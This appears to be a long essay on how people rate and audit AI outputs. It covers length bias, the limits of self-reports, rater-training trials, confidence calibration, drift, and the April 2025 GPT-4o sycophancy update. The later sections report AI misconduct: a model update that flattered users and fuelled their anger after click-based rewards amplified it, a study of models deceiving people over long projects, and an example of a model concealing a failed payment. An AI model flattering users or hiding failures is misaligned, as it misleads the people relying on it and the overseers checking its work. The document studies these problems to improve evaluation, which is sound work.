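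Length had the strongest link with the scores, although the survey of priorities hadn't asked about it. Among answers to the same prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a score 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale, after the researchers controlled for other measured features and for which model wrote the answer. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.93 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with scores 2.14 points lower.

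Chen and colleagues then checked whether people who prioritised a quality also rewarded it more. They found no clear relationship when they used simple measures of the text, such as the density of numbers and capitalised words for factual content. But people did favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on the qualities they cared about. Those who prioritised creativity, for example, tended to give relatively higher scores to models that others found creative. This link disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with a different quality, so a general liking for better models doesn't explain it alone.

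People's reasons for individual choices followed the same pattern. Participants who said they chose an answer because it was helpful usually also rated it as helpful, but their reasons were only slightly related to the answer's measured features. Longer answers also seemed more factual to them. A participant could therefore truthfully say that she chose an answer because it seemed informative, even if it seemed informative because it was long. The data can't show how often this happened, because longer answers may really have contained more information, and participants gave their reasons and perceptions at the same time.

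These results don't show that people were unaware of rewarding length, since the survey never gave them a chance to say so. Some participants volunteered a preference in comments on their conversations, asking for shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave less credit for length, and those who had asked for longer ones gave more. Participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities added no detectable information about how they treated length. A developer who wants to know how a rater treats length should therefore ask about length rather than "helpfulness" or "clarity".

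Even so, such comments improved predictions of which answer a person would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points, from a baseline of 65.8%. Fitted weights weren't much use for individuals either. When Chen and colleagues estimated a person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the estimates were almost unrelated. Participants had a median of only six conversations, whereas Morris and colleagues used 100 choices per person because their simulations had shown they needed many. A developer who wants to check one rater's self-knowledge will probably need about 100 carefully designed comparisons.

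### When to trust a reported reason

These experiments suggest that people report their reasons best when a few explicit attributes vary clearly from one item to the next. For example, a rater who checks whether an answer gives the refund deadline, the address and the cost of postage can probably say which was missing. It may also help to tell people in advance to pay attention to how they choose. Morris and colleagues did this but didn't test whether it made a difference.

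Raters' reports deserve much less trust when the influence is something nobody regards as a reason. Raters are unlikely to write that they chose a response because it appeared on the right or because they were tired. They may also be unwilling to admit an influence such as the author's race, or may avoid thinking about it, so Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to social biases.

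The two kinds of influence call for different checks.

| Possible influence | How far to rely on the rater's report | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| A missing instruction | Often reliable | See whether the rater marks down other answers that lack it |
| Length | More useful if the question mentions length | Vary length while keeping the content the same |
| Confident tone | Doubtful, because it can make an answer seem accurate | Vary the tone of both correct and incorrect answers |
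| Position on the screen | Very little | Put the responses in random order |
| The author's identity | Very little | Hide the name or change it at random |

A specific reason is more useful than a general one because the developer can test it. The psychiatrist wanted replies to remind users that they were talking to an AI, and anyone with the scores can check whether the replies that got high marks contained such a reminder and the others didn't. But "it felt more professional" fits almost any pattern of scores, so the developer would first have to find out what the rater was reacting to, as with the "creepy" reply.

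Even a reason that matches the scores may not have caused them. The replies with a reminder may also have been longer, and raters may have been responding to the length. A counterfactual pair, in which the two replies differ only in the reminder, could test this. Raters' reasons are therefore a good source of hypotheses for experiments, especially when a rater notices a problem that the people who wrote the rubric hadn't thought of.

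Self-reports can also help without explaining anything, as when people's attitudes to AI predicted how accurately they checked its suggestions.

### Reports of one's own bias

Asking raters whether they are biased is less informative than asking for their reasons. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that people generally considered themselves less prone to a range of biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. Most participants who had rated themselves as better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate after reading a description of this bias. In another study, people recognised that someone else's explanation of a test result was self-serving but considered their own similar explanation unbiased.

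If 100 raters all claim to be less biased than the median rater, about half of them must be right, but their claims don't show which half. Anyone's denial of bias is therefore weak evidence that they are unbiased. The participants' reaction to the description also suggests that a course on bias could teach raters to recognise it in their colleagues but not in themselves.

One explanation is that people judge whether others are biased by what they do, but judge themselves by searching their own thoughts for a biased motive. Someone who marks down answers in Nigerian English may find no hostility in her thoughts and conclude that she has been fair. Comparing her scores for the same answers in two dialects would be much better evidence.

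In *People See More of Their Biases in Algorithms*, Begum Celiktutan, Romain Cadario and Carey Morewedge (2024) found a way to get people to view their own decisions more as an outsider would. Participants made judgements that characteristics such as race, gender or age could influence. They later rated the bias in either those decisions or the decisions of an algorithm trained on them. They saw more bias in the algorithm's decisions, even when these were identical to their own and they had a financial incentive to answer honestly.

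Participants saw about as much bias in an algorithm trained on their decisions as in another person's decisions, so they seem to have been unusually lenient towards themselves rather than especially harsh on algorithms. They saw less bias in their own decisions than in the algorithm's when the influence was irrelevant, such as race, but not when it was relevant, such as customer reviews. This difference was largest among people with a strong bias blind spot. Participants were more likely to correct decisions for bias when they believed an algorithm had made them.

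A developer could use this result by training a small model on one rater's labels and asking the rater to review the model's decisions. This review might reveal habits that the rater would deny if asked directly. But the rater may also see bias where there is none and correct scores that were fair, so the developer would still have to check both the original and corrected scores against reference items.

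### Reading traces

Developers can also record how raters read, which doesn't require raters to know or admit anything. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 crowd workers compare pairs of AI responses shown as blurred text. Moving the mouse over the text made a small part of it readable, so the researchers could record what each person read, in what order and for how long. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs.

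Raters reread text in 54% of comparisons. They reread the chosen response more often (38.4%) than the rejected one (25.4%). They also skipped more words in the rejected response, mostly near the end. A rater may stop reading because a response is clearly worse, but an answer that starts badly and ends well could lose unfairly.

Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something than those who disagreed. Those who disagreed read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315), moved between the sections slightly more often, and were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses. The proportion of words read did not differ detectably between the two groups.

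These differences are too small to identify a careless rater, and raters who agree can still be wrong. Hard comparisons could also cause both slow reading and disagreement. De Langis and colleagues suggest that developers could flag people who reread repeatedly as having low confidence, but that seems premature because their data link rereading with higher agreement. A better test would use reference items to check whether rereading goes with correct judgements.

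Traces are more useful for ruling out an explanation than for confirming one. If a rater spends five seconds on a strange sentence, she may be impressed, annoyed or confused by it. But if she writes that she rejected a response because of an error in its last paragraph, and the trace shows that she never uncovered that paragraph, the error can't have influenced her choice. The developer would need to check this in the raw mouse record, because the researchers' usual measure ignores any word uncovered for less than 160 milliseconds, and the rater may have glimpsed some of those. The blurred display also slows people down, as several participants in a pilot study complained, so raters may read differently when they can see the whole page.

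## Trials of rater training

Raters often can't say what swayed them, so a developer can't remove a bias just by asking them about it. The developer can instead train raters and check whether their judgements improve. Psychologists have run such trials since the 1970s, mostly with people who appraise employees or examine medical students.

### Four kinds of training

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) divided rater training into four kinds. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) uses the same division.

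| Training | What happens in a session | Example with AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rater-error | The trainer describes common errors, shows how they distort scores and discusses how to avoid them | A warning against giving nearly every reply a 5 |
| Performance-dimension | Raters learn what each criterion covers, and may help to design or revise the scale | Sorting remarks about a reply into "accuracy" and "tone" |
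| Behavioural-observation | Raters practise noticing and recording what happened before they judge it | Listing the false claims in a transcript before scoring it |
| Frame-of-reference | Raters score examples, compare their scores with experts' and discuss the differences | Scoring ten replies that experts have already scored |

Trainers warn raters about errors such as leniency (scoring too generously), central tendency (staying near the middle of the scale) and the halo effect (letting one strong impression influence every other score).

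Observation training teaches raters to separate what they saw from how they interpreted it. "The chatbot changed the subject twice" is an observation, while "the chatbot was evasive" is an interpretation. Setnik, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching raters to see*, argue that raters need this practice because they must notice things themselves, even with a rubric. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of people who handle search dogs, found that a list of benchmarks alone wasn't enough for at least some of the raters. Kogan, Hatala and colleagues (2017), in *Guidelines*, similarly warn medical schools not to assume that a good assessment form makes training unnecessary.

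### A frame-of-reference session

Suppose a phone company's chatbot explains to customers why their bills have gone up, and Nadia is learning to rate its replies.

1. The trainer defines the dimensions. Accuracy is whether the reply gives the true cause of the increase, usefulness is whether it tells the customer what she can do about it, and tone is whether it is polite.
2. The trainer shows replies that experts have already scored, and explains the scores. For usefulness, a 1 gives no next step, a 3 tells the customer to contact support without saying how, and a 5 explains how to cancel the charge.
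3. Nadia scores four new replies for usefulness on her own.
4. She compares her scores with the experts'.
5. She and the trainer discuss the gaps.
6. She scores another set of replies.

Her first set of scores might look like this:

| Reply | Experts | Nadia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains politely how to cancel the charge | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Apologises warmly but gives no next step | 1 | 3 | +2 |
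| Explains bluntly how to cancel the charge | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Says to contact support, but not how | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Nadia's average is 3.5, the same as the experts', so a check of her severity would find nothing wrong. But she counts tone as part of usefulness. When the trainer asks about the second reply, she explains that an upset customer needs an apology. The trainer can agree and still point out that the rubric credits apologies under tone.

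Her gaps average 1 point, ignoring plus and minus signs. If the average falls to half a point on the next set, she has probably understood the distinction, although four replies are too few to rule out luck. The next set should contain different replies, because otherwise she might remember the answers.

### Gains in accuracy, and the trouble with warnings

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, found that frame-of-reference training makes raters more accurate. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) put the gain at d = 0.83 and Roch and colleagues (2012) put it at d = 0.50, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If accuracy follows a normal curve in both groups, a randomly chosen trained rater would be more accurate than a randomly chosen untrained one about 72% of the time under the first estimate and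 64% under the second. Woehr and Huffcutt also found a gain of d = 0.77 from observation training, which researchers have tested much less.

Warning raters about errors has a worse record. Several studies found that it reduces the errors the trainer names, but Bernardin and Pence reported in 1980 that it can also make ratings less accurate. Suppose a reply deserves a 5 for accuracy, clarity and tone. A rater who has learned that identical scores are a sign of the halo effect might give it 5, 4 and 3. Her scores show less halo, but two of them are wrong. A warning about leniency could also make ratings less accurate if most of a model's replies are good.

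Rosales Sánchez and colleagues compared the kinds of training directly. They had 85 psychology students watch a video of a fictional office worker over five days and rate his job performance from 1 to 9. The students rated him before training, shortly afterwards and a month later. Three experts had agreed on a score of 4.9. The table shows how far each group's ratings were from that score on average.

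| Training | Before | After | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance-dimension and frame-of-reference | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Behavioural-observation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Rater-error | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All four kinds | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| None | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Students in the rater-error group raised their average score on a quiz about bias from 2.7 to 7.7 out of 10, but their ratings came no closer to the experts'. A developer who quizzes raters after a course on bias could therefore conclude that the course had worked even if the ratings had not improved.

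The gains in the other groups are less certain than they look. Every group began by rating the worker more generously than the experts did, so a course that simply made students stricter would have brought them closer to 4.9. The students rated only one worker, so the results can't show whether they became better at telling good work from bad. They also chose sessions that suited their timetables, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Because one group received both performance-dimension and frame-of-reference training, its results can't show which of the two helped.

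In a second study, with 42 employees, the average distance from the experts' ratings fell from 0.7 to 0.2 among those who received all four kinds of training, and from 1.1 to 0.9 among those who received none. The trained employees' ratings were significantly closer to the experts' overall, but they had also started closer. They also became more accurate in rating how helpful the worker was to colleagues, which no form of training had improved among the students.

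### Stricter but no more accurate

Trials with medical examiners have been less encouraging. In *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies of training for examiners who score students as they carry out clinical tasks. Most sessions meant to align examiners' scoring used frame-of-reference methods, and the results were inconsistent.

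In a 2014 study by Weitz and colleagues, 21 physicians scored videos of 242 students performing a physical examination. Some of the physicians had attended a 90-minute workshop four days earlier, where they scored and discussed four videos. These physicians were stricter than the others but no more accurate. This could happen if raters moved from slightly too generous to slightly too harsh, which would leave them just as far from the right score. In other studies in the review, trained examiners gave lower marks or failed more students, but the researchers didn't always check whether the lower marks were more accurate.

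The largest trial, by Yeates and colleagues, randomly assigned 171 assessors at 12 medical schools to watch and discuss two benchmark videos for 35 minutes or to receive no such training. Both groups then scored two other performances, one borderline and one good. Training didn't improve accuracy overall, but it did for the borderline performance, and it brought unusually harsh or generous assessors closer to the rest. These two findings were secondary outcomes, so they are weaker evidence than the main result. They are plausible, though, because most people already recognise a good performance, and examples can help most where they are unsure.

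A smaller trial had a better result. In *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 36 physical therapists either to two 90-minute online sessions or to studying the scoring rubric on their own. The trained therapists' scores agreed better with the correct ones after the sessions and at a follow-up a month later. Therapists who were already accurate didn't benefit. Since the control group also had the rubric, the result suggests that discussing scored examples can improve accuracy more than reading the rubric alone.

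Longer training wasn't reliably better. Newble and colleagues gave one group of examiners a 30-minute session, a second group the same session plus two hours of group discussion, and a third group no training. Agreement didn't significantly improve in any group. Another review, *Rater Training in Medical Education*, describes a trial with 44 surgeons in which immersive training led to 88% accuracy and a quicker version to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. It also describes a video on rater errors that didn't improve agreement among eight surgeons, although those who watched it wrote more specific comments.

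Many of these studies were small, and Thampy and colleagues didn't formally assess their quality, so they can't tell whether training often fails or whether weak studies often miss its benefits.

### Training people to rate AI outputs

AI researchers commonly train their raters, but it is hard to find trials of whether the training makes them better at judging the quality of AI outputs. Published papers mostly describe how the raters were trained. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters scored the same five conversations separately, then discussed their disagreements with a moderator and agreed on how to interpret the rubric. They left the rubric unchanged and took only informal notes, so a rater who joined later would have trouble learning what they had agreed.

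In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters of AI advice first score the same ten responses, mostly on scales from 0 to 3, and discuss any scores that differ by two points or more. That threshold would miss a rater who always scores one point lower than the other. The raters are also supposed to find and correct systematic biases, such as scoring one criterion too low, but they would need reference items to learn which of them is wrong.

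*SafeTutors* (2026) describes a fuller procedure for labelling the replies of AI tutors as safe or unsafe. For each of 11 kinds of risk, annotators study a clearly safe reply, a clearly unsafe one and a borderline one, with explanations. They then label a trial set, discuss their disagreements, and start the main task only if they match at least 80% of the set's expert labels.

Such a test can also pass weak workers and fail strong ones, especially if it is short. The crowd workers in *SafeTutors* had to match the experts on 12 of 15 replies. If the labels are independent, a worker who matches the experts 70% of the time in the long run has about a 30% chance of passing, while one who matches them 85% of the time has about an 18% chance of failing. With 30 replies and the same 80% pass mark, the weaker worker's chance of passing falls to about 16%.

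A qualification test selects people but doesn't necessarily teach them anything. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) tested 230 people on marking errors in AI-written text and invited only 50 of them to do the main task. Those 50 would probably have been better on average than all 230 even if nobody had learned anything. To find out whether training works, a developer would have to train a random half of the applicants and compare the accuracy of the two halves, including people who would normally fail the test.

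### Two experiments on spotting AI-written text

Some researchers have tested training on a neighbouring task, deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, used stories, news articles and recipes, half of them by GPT-3, an early large language model. Without training, crowd workers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers tried three short forms of training with new workers:

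- Written instructions told workers to look for repetition and factual errors, and not to rely on grammar or style. Accuracy was 52%.
- Three practice texts came with the right answer and an explanation after each guess. Accuracy was 55%, the only significant improvement.
- Three practice pairs showed a human text beside an AI text, again with answers and explanations. Accuracy was 53%.

Practice changed what workers paid attention to. Remarks about the content of a text rose from 25% to 50% of the reasons the researchers classified, while those about its form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. But agreement stayed close to zero, and the share of answers in which workers said a text was "definitely" human or AI-written rose from about 50% to 65%, much more than their accuracy did. The untrained workers had taken part in an earlier experiment, so chance differences between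 the groups may account for some of the gain.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of texts, each with one text by a person and one by GPT-4o. A randomly chosen group learned the right answer after every pair, while the rest received no feedback until the end. The group with immediate feedback was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the other group. Its odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group didn't improve.

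The feedback also weakened people's misleading habit of assuming that the text they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, their odds of being right were 7.9 times higher when the human text seemed easier to read than when the AI text did. With feedback, they were 3.4 times higher. Seeing their mistakes seems to have taught participants to rely less on readability, though nobody had told them to.

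Both experiments concern a question with a known answer, which makes feedback easier to give than on a question without one, such as whether a reply is tactful. Milička and colleagues also didn't test participants again on a later day, so their study doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

### Telling raters about dialect

A short explanation may be enough to change a judgement if raters have misunderstood what they are reading. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Maarten Sap, Dallas Card and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers whether tweets in African American English were offensive. Workers who were told a tweet's probable dialect, or who were also asked to consider the author's likely race, were less likely to call it offensive than workers given neither prompt.

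This result suggests that some of the original labels came from unfamiliarity with the dialect. But fewer "offensive" labels aren't necessarily more accurate ones, because a cue might also lead raters to excuse abuse. A developer could check with reference items in the dialect. Suppose raters flag 80 of 100 abusive posts and 30 of 100 harmless ones. Here are two results that the cue might have:

| | Abusive posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Sensitivity, d′ |
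|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 80 | 30 | 1.37 |
| Raters understand the dialect better | 78 | 12 | 1.95 |
| Raters mainly become more lenient | 60 | 12 | 1.43 |

Raters flag the same number of harmless posts in the last two rows, so a study with only harmless posts couldn't show the difference between those rows. Only the better understanding shown in the second row makes raters much better at telling abuse from ordinary speech.

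### How far results from other fields carry over

The main argument for using frame-of-reference training with AI raters is that their task resembles a medical examiner's. An examiner and a rater of chatbot replies both apply a rubric to a performance, and both can confuse one criterion with another, as Nadia did. Developers also have an advantage over medical schools because they can give raters feedback on hundreds of short items, whereas most examiners in the trials saw only a few videos.

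Other differences make the size of the benefit hard to predict. People who appraise an employee must remember what the employee did, while a rater can usually reread a chatbot's reply. Training in observation and memory may therefore help little with short replies but more with long transcripts. Experienced doctors already have firm standards, which could explain why short workshops changed them so little. Crowd workers new to a task might learn more, though they may also be in more of a hurry.

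Careful practice with scored examples is a reasonable choice on this evidence, but it would be optimistic to expect an effect of 0.50 or 0.83 for AI raters. The trials give better grounds for expecting a benefit on borderline items and for raters who start far from the standard. A developer can measure the effect on its own raters with little extra work by delaying training for a random half of new raters by a week and comparing both halves on the same reference items.

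### Debiasing and implicit-bias training

Some courses aim to reduce people's bias whatever they are judging. Carey Morewedge, Haewon Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested single sessions of this kind. Participants either played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback or watched an explanatory video. The sessions covered six biases, including confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and the bias blind spot. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and 24% two or three months later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% at both times.

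These are large effects for one session, but the researchers measured them with questions designed to reveal the same biases the course had taught. Rating a chatbot's reply is a different task, with no cue that a bias may be involved. A later study gives some reason to think the training can transfer. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge gave students a separate business exercise and found that those who had played the game were less likely to choose an inferior solution that confirmed their first hypothesis. Confirmation bias could also affect an auditor who forms an early theory about a model, but neither study tested whether training stops people favouring long answers or a familiar dialect.

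Implicit-bias training targets automatic associations, such as a quicker link between a racial group and something unpleasant. Researchers usually measure these by how fast people sort words and pictures. Patrick Forscher, Calvin Lai and colleagues combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (2019). Many procedures changed the measured associations, usually only slightly, and those changes did not explain changes in behaviour.

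Most of the studies involved a single session, so the analysis can't show much about long programmes. But it does show that a better score on an association test is poor evidence of fairer ratings. A developer worried about how raters treat Nigerian English should run the two-dialect comparison before and after the course.

Debiasing and rater-error training both tell people what to avoid but don't always show them what a correct judgement looks like. A rater who knows she favours long answers still has to decide how many points to take off, and if she takes off too many, she'll be biased against long answers instead. Feedback on scored examples can show her how much to correct.

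### Training raters to judge their own confidence

Training can also improve raters' confidence calibration. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better. It applies to a rater's confidence in her labels as well as to a model's confidence in its answers.

Suppose a rater gets 7 of 10 labels right. If she states 90% confidence every time, her score is:

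0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

If she states 70% every time, it is:

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

Her labels are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes only from a more honest statement of confidence. In general, a rater with accuracy p who always states confidence c has a score of:

Brier score = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The second part is the penalty for misjudging her own accuracy. Here it is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, the difference between the two scores. Teaching her to say 70% removes this part. If she states the same confidence every time, she can reduce the first part only by getting better at the task.

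A rater who states 70% confidence in every label and is right 70% of the time is well calibrated, but her stated confidence doesn't help a developer decide which labels need a second opinion. Suppose instead that she labels 20 replies. She states 90% confidence on ten and gets nine right, and states 50% on the other ten and gets five right. She is still right 70% of the time, but her Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. The developer can now send the ten doubtful labels to someone else. Training should therefore teach raters to tell their stronger answers from their weaker ones, as well as to be modest.

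In the experiment by Milička and colleagues, people without feedback were right less than half the time when they chose the highest of seven confidence levels, which was their lowest accuracy at any level. People with feedback did much better at the highest level, although the two groups were about equally confident on average (4.3 without feedback and 4.2 with it). However, in the researchers' statistical model, the link between higher confidence and greater accuracy in the feedback group could be due to chance. Feedback clearly helped with false certainty, but the study is weaker evidence that participants learned which of their answers to trust.

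Welton Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, report that less than an hour of training in probability and common biases improved Brier scores for predictions about world events by 6 to 11% in forecasting tournaments that ran over four years. The training covered several skills, so the gain may have come from better predictions as well as better calibration. Forecasters also eventually find out what happened, whereas most raters never learn whether a label was right. A developer who wants raters to stay calibrated therefore has to keep giving them items with known answers.

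### Drift after training

A rater who passes a test may be using a different standard a few weeks later. Fatigue can change the standard, and so can the outputs, because an average reply looks good after a hundred poor ones. Thampy and colleagues mention evidence that examiners' judgements can shift for reasons like these even during one exam. If a developer's newest model writes better than the last, raters may also come to expect more and give lower scores to replies they would once have scored 4.

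Trials provide little evidence on how long the effects of training last. The therapists in Watari and colleagues' study remained more accurate after a month. Newble and colleagues found no significant benefit after two months, but they hadn't tested for an initial benefit. None of the 20 studies reviewed by Thampy and colleagues examined refresher courses, though many institutions require them.

For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), researchers checked for drift after every batch by looking at each annotator's agreement with the others and time per story. They examined unusual cases by hand and replaced about 360 responses from annotators who failed the checks. This can catch an annotator who becomes careless, but the agreement check misses drift shared by the whole team, because the annotators still agree with each other.

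*ESC-Skills* (2026) repeated 5% of the items and excluded any annotator whose two scores differed by two points or more on over a fifth of the repeats. With 100 items, there would be five repeats, so an annotator would be excluded only if her scores differed that much on at least two of them. Someone whose standard slipped by one point on a five-point scale would pass.

Reference items can reveal a shift that the whole team shares. Suppose raters match the expert scores on average for a set of 20 items in the first week, but score later sets 0.2 points too low in the sixth week and 0.5 points too low in the twelfth. The developer should retrain them or adjust their later scores. Otherwise, a new model scored in the twelfth week will appear half a point worse than an equally good one scored in the first. The sets have to be comparable in difficulty, and experts should settle all their scores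 before the project begins, since experts can drift too.

Raters sometimes have a good reason for changing how they score. After seeing thousands of replies, they may have noticed a fault that the rubric's writers overlooked. If scores for one type of reply fall suddenly, it is worth asking raters about those replies before retraining anyone.

### When the expert key is wrong

Training raters to match experts also teaches them the experts' biases. Most trials can't detect this because they measure accuracy against the experts' scores. Suppose the experts score every long reply one point too high, and training moves new raters from 0.2 points too high to 0.8. The raters' measured accuracy on long replies would rise even though their scores had become less accurate.

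| | Distance from the experts' scores | Distance from the right scores |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After training | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Researchers would report such a trial as a great success, although the ratings are four times further from the right scores than before training. Greater strictness is ambiguous for the same reason. Thampy and colleagues note that examiners may have moved closer to the agreed standard or suppressed legitimate professional judgement.

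Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, write that disagreement between examiners can be seen as error or as a legitimate difference of opinion between experts. According to Thampy and colleagues, the 16 examiners in that study reacted differently when their scores didn't match the experts'. Some adjusted, while others dismissed the expert score, particularly when they found its justification unconvincing. The examiners also thought less carefully about a performance if they already knew its score.

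A trainer can use such resistance to check the key. If raters score on their own and write down their reasons before they see the experts' scores, the trainer has a record of judgements that the key hasn't influenced. When several raters object to the same expert score for the same reason, the experts should look at it again, though some objections will be mistaken.

Having raters score counterfactual pairs before and after training is a more direct test. If the effect of length grows from 0.2 to 0.8 points, training has made the bias worse, no matter how closely the raters now match the key. Developers can also report accuracy separately on items with an outside check.

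Some disagreements between raters have no outside check that can settle them. Even after practising together, the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed about whether a reply should remind users that they are talking to an AI. Training Rater A to follow Rater C's standard would have raised their agreement, but it wouldn't have shown that users need the reminder. A developer can reasonably choose C's standard as a policy and train raters to apply it. Their agreement is then evidence that they have learned the policy, but the developer still has to justify the policy by its effects on users.

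## How auditors check their own judgement

Auditors seldom get as much practice or feedback as raters, whom a developer can train on hundreds of short replies and correct against reference items. An auditor may have only forty long transcripts from one model, and often knows which model it is, who built it and what people suspect it of doing. The auditor may also have to judge a motive, such as whether the model meant to deceive someone, and usually no outside fact can settle the question.

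### Why agreement and averaging help less

Suppose an auditor reads forty transcripts of a model keeping a company's accounts and concludes that it concealed a failed payment in three of them. A second auditor also flags three transcripts, two of them the same. They agree on 38 of the 40, and kappa is 0.64. If the second auditor had passed one of the two they both flagged, kappa would have been 0.36. With so few cases of concealment, a single verdict can change kappa from respectable to poor.

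Reading more transcripts would help but takes a long time. For *LH-Deception* (2025), a study of how models deceive people during long simulated projects, an expert needed three hours to review one 16-round interaction. At that rate, forty such transcripts would take one person 120 hours.

Adding auditors and averaging their verdicts reduces the errors they make independently. But auditors who start from the same suspicion tend to make the same errors. If each auditor's errors have variance σ² and any two auditors' errors have a correlation of ρ, then for k auditors:

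variance of the average error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If auditors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three auditors' scores reduces the variance by a third, and no number of auditors can reduce it by more than half. The average may not mean much either. If two auditors think the model lied and the third thinks it misread a date, the developer needs to find out who is right, and a score of "two-thirds deceptive" doesn't help.

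### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

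Before the release, OpenAI had mixed evidence:

| Source of evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which test the model on prepared datasets | Generally good |
| A/B tests, which try the new version on a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A release test for sycophancy | OpenAI didn't have one |

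OpenAI released the update and later said that doing so was the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the company's biggest mistake was to follow the automated evaluations and A/B tests rather than the testers.

It is easier to see in hindsight that testers' unease about an update was warranted. OpenAI doesn't report how many testers objected, or how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 40% of good ones. An update that makes them uneasy has only an 18% chance of being bad. If they feel uneasy about just 10% of good updates, the chance is 47%. A developer can estimate these rates by recording testers' reactions. Even an 18% chance might justify a few more days of testing, but it would be a poor reason to abandon the update.

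The A/B tests were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of click. If users tend to favour agreeable replies, their clicks could have made the model more agreeable and then improved its test results. OpenAI thinks user feedback probably did amplify the problem. Its early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

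### What would have shown that the unease was warranted

A feeling that a model is slightly off is much like the rater's feeling that a reply is "creepy". The testers may have noticed the flattery, which OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage. Or they may have disliked an unfamiliar style. OpenAI says some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and that it hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy. So the withdrawal shows that the update was bad, but not that every uneasy tester had noticed what was wrong with it.

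OpenAI could have shown the testers replies from the old and new versions without saying which was which. If they still objected mainly to the new replies, they were responding to the text rather than to news of an update. An editor could then have cut the flattery from those replies and kept the advice. If the testers' unease went away, flattery was probably the cause.

OpenAI could also have tested the model without relying on anyone's feelings. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) used 1,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault. Each model was given every conflict twice, once from each side. If a model's replies clear both people of wrongdoing, they favour whoever is speaking, and researchers can detect this without deciding who was right. If the new GPT-4o had done this much more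 often than the old one, OpenAI would have had a specific reason to delay the release.

Such a test should use the same product that people will use. ChatGPT-5.3 sided with both people in 20% of conflicts through the API, but in about 45% through the ordinary chat interface. The rate for DeepSeek's model fell from 82% to 43%. Klem and Peters couldn't tell which features of the interfaces caused these differences.

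OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and will block a release over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. This gives testers more influence, but someone still has to investigate what they are reacting to.

### How people check an AI judge's verdicts

In many audits, a language model judges the transcripts and people check a sample of its verdicts. Klem and Peters checked GPT-4o's verdicts this way for three other kinds of sycophancy. Two people each judged 100 responses using the same rubrics, without knowing which model or interface had produced them.

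| | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between each person and the AI judge | Share each person flagged | Share the AI judge flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating the user | 0.56 | 0.26 and 0.27 | 63% and 58% | 72% |
| Softening criticism | 0.36 | 0.34 and 0.22 | 26% and 30% | 40% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 0.62 | 0.30 and 0.19 | 31% and 36% | 53% |

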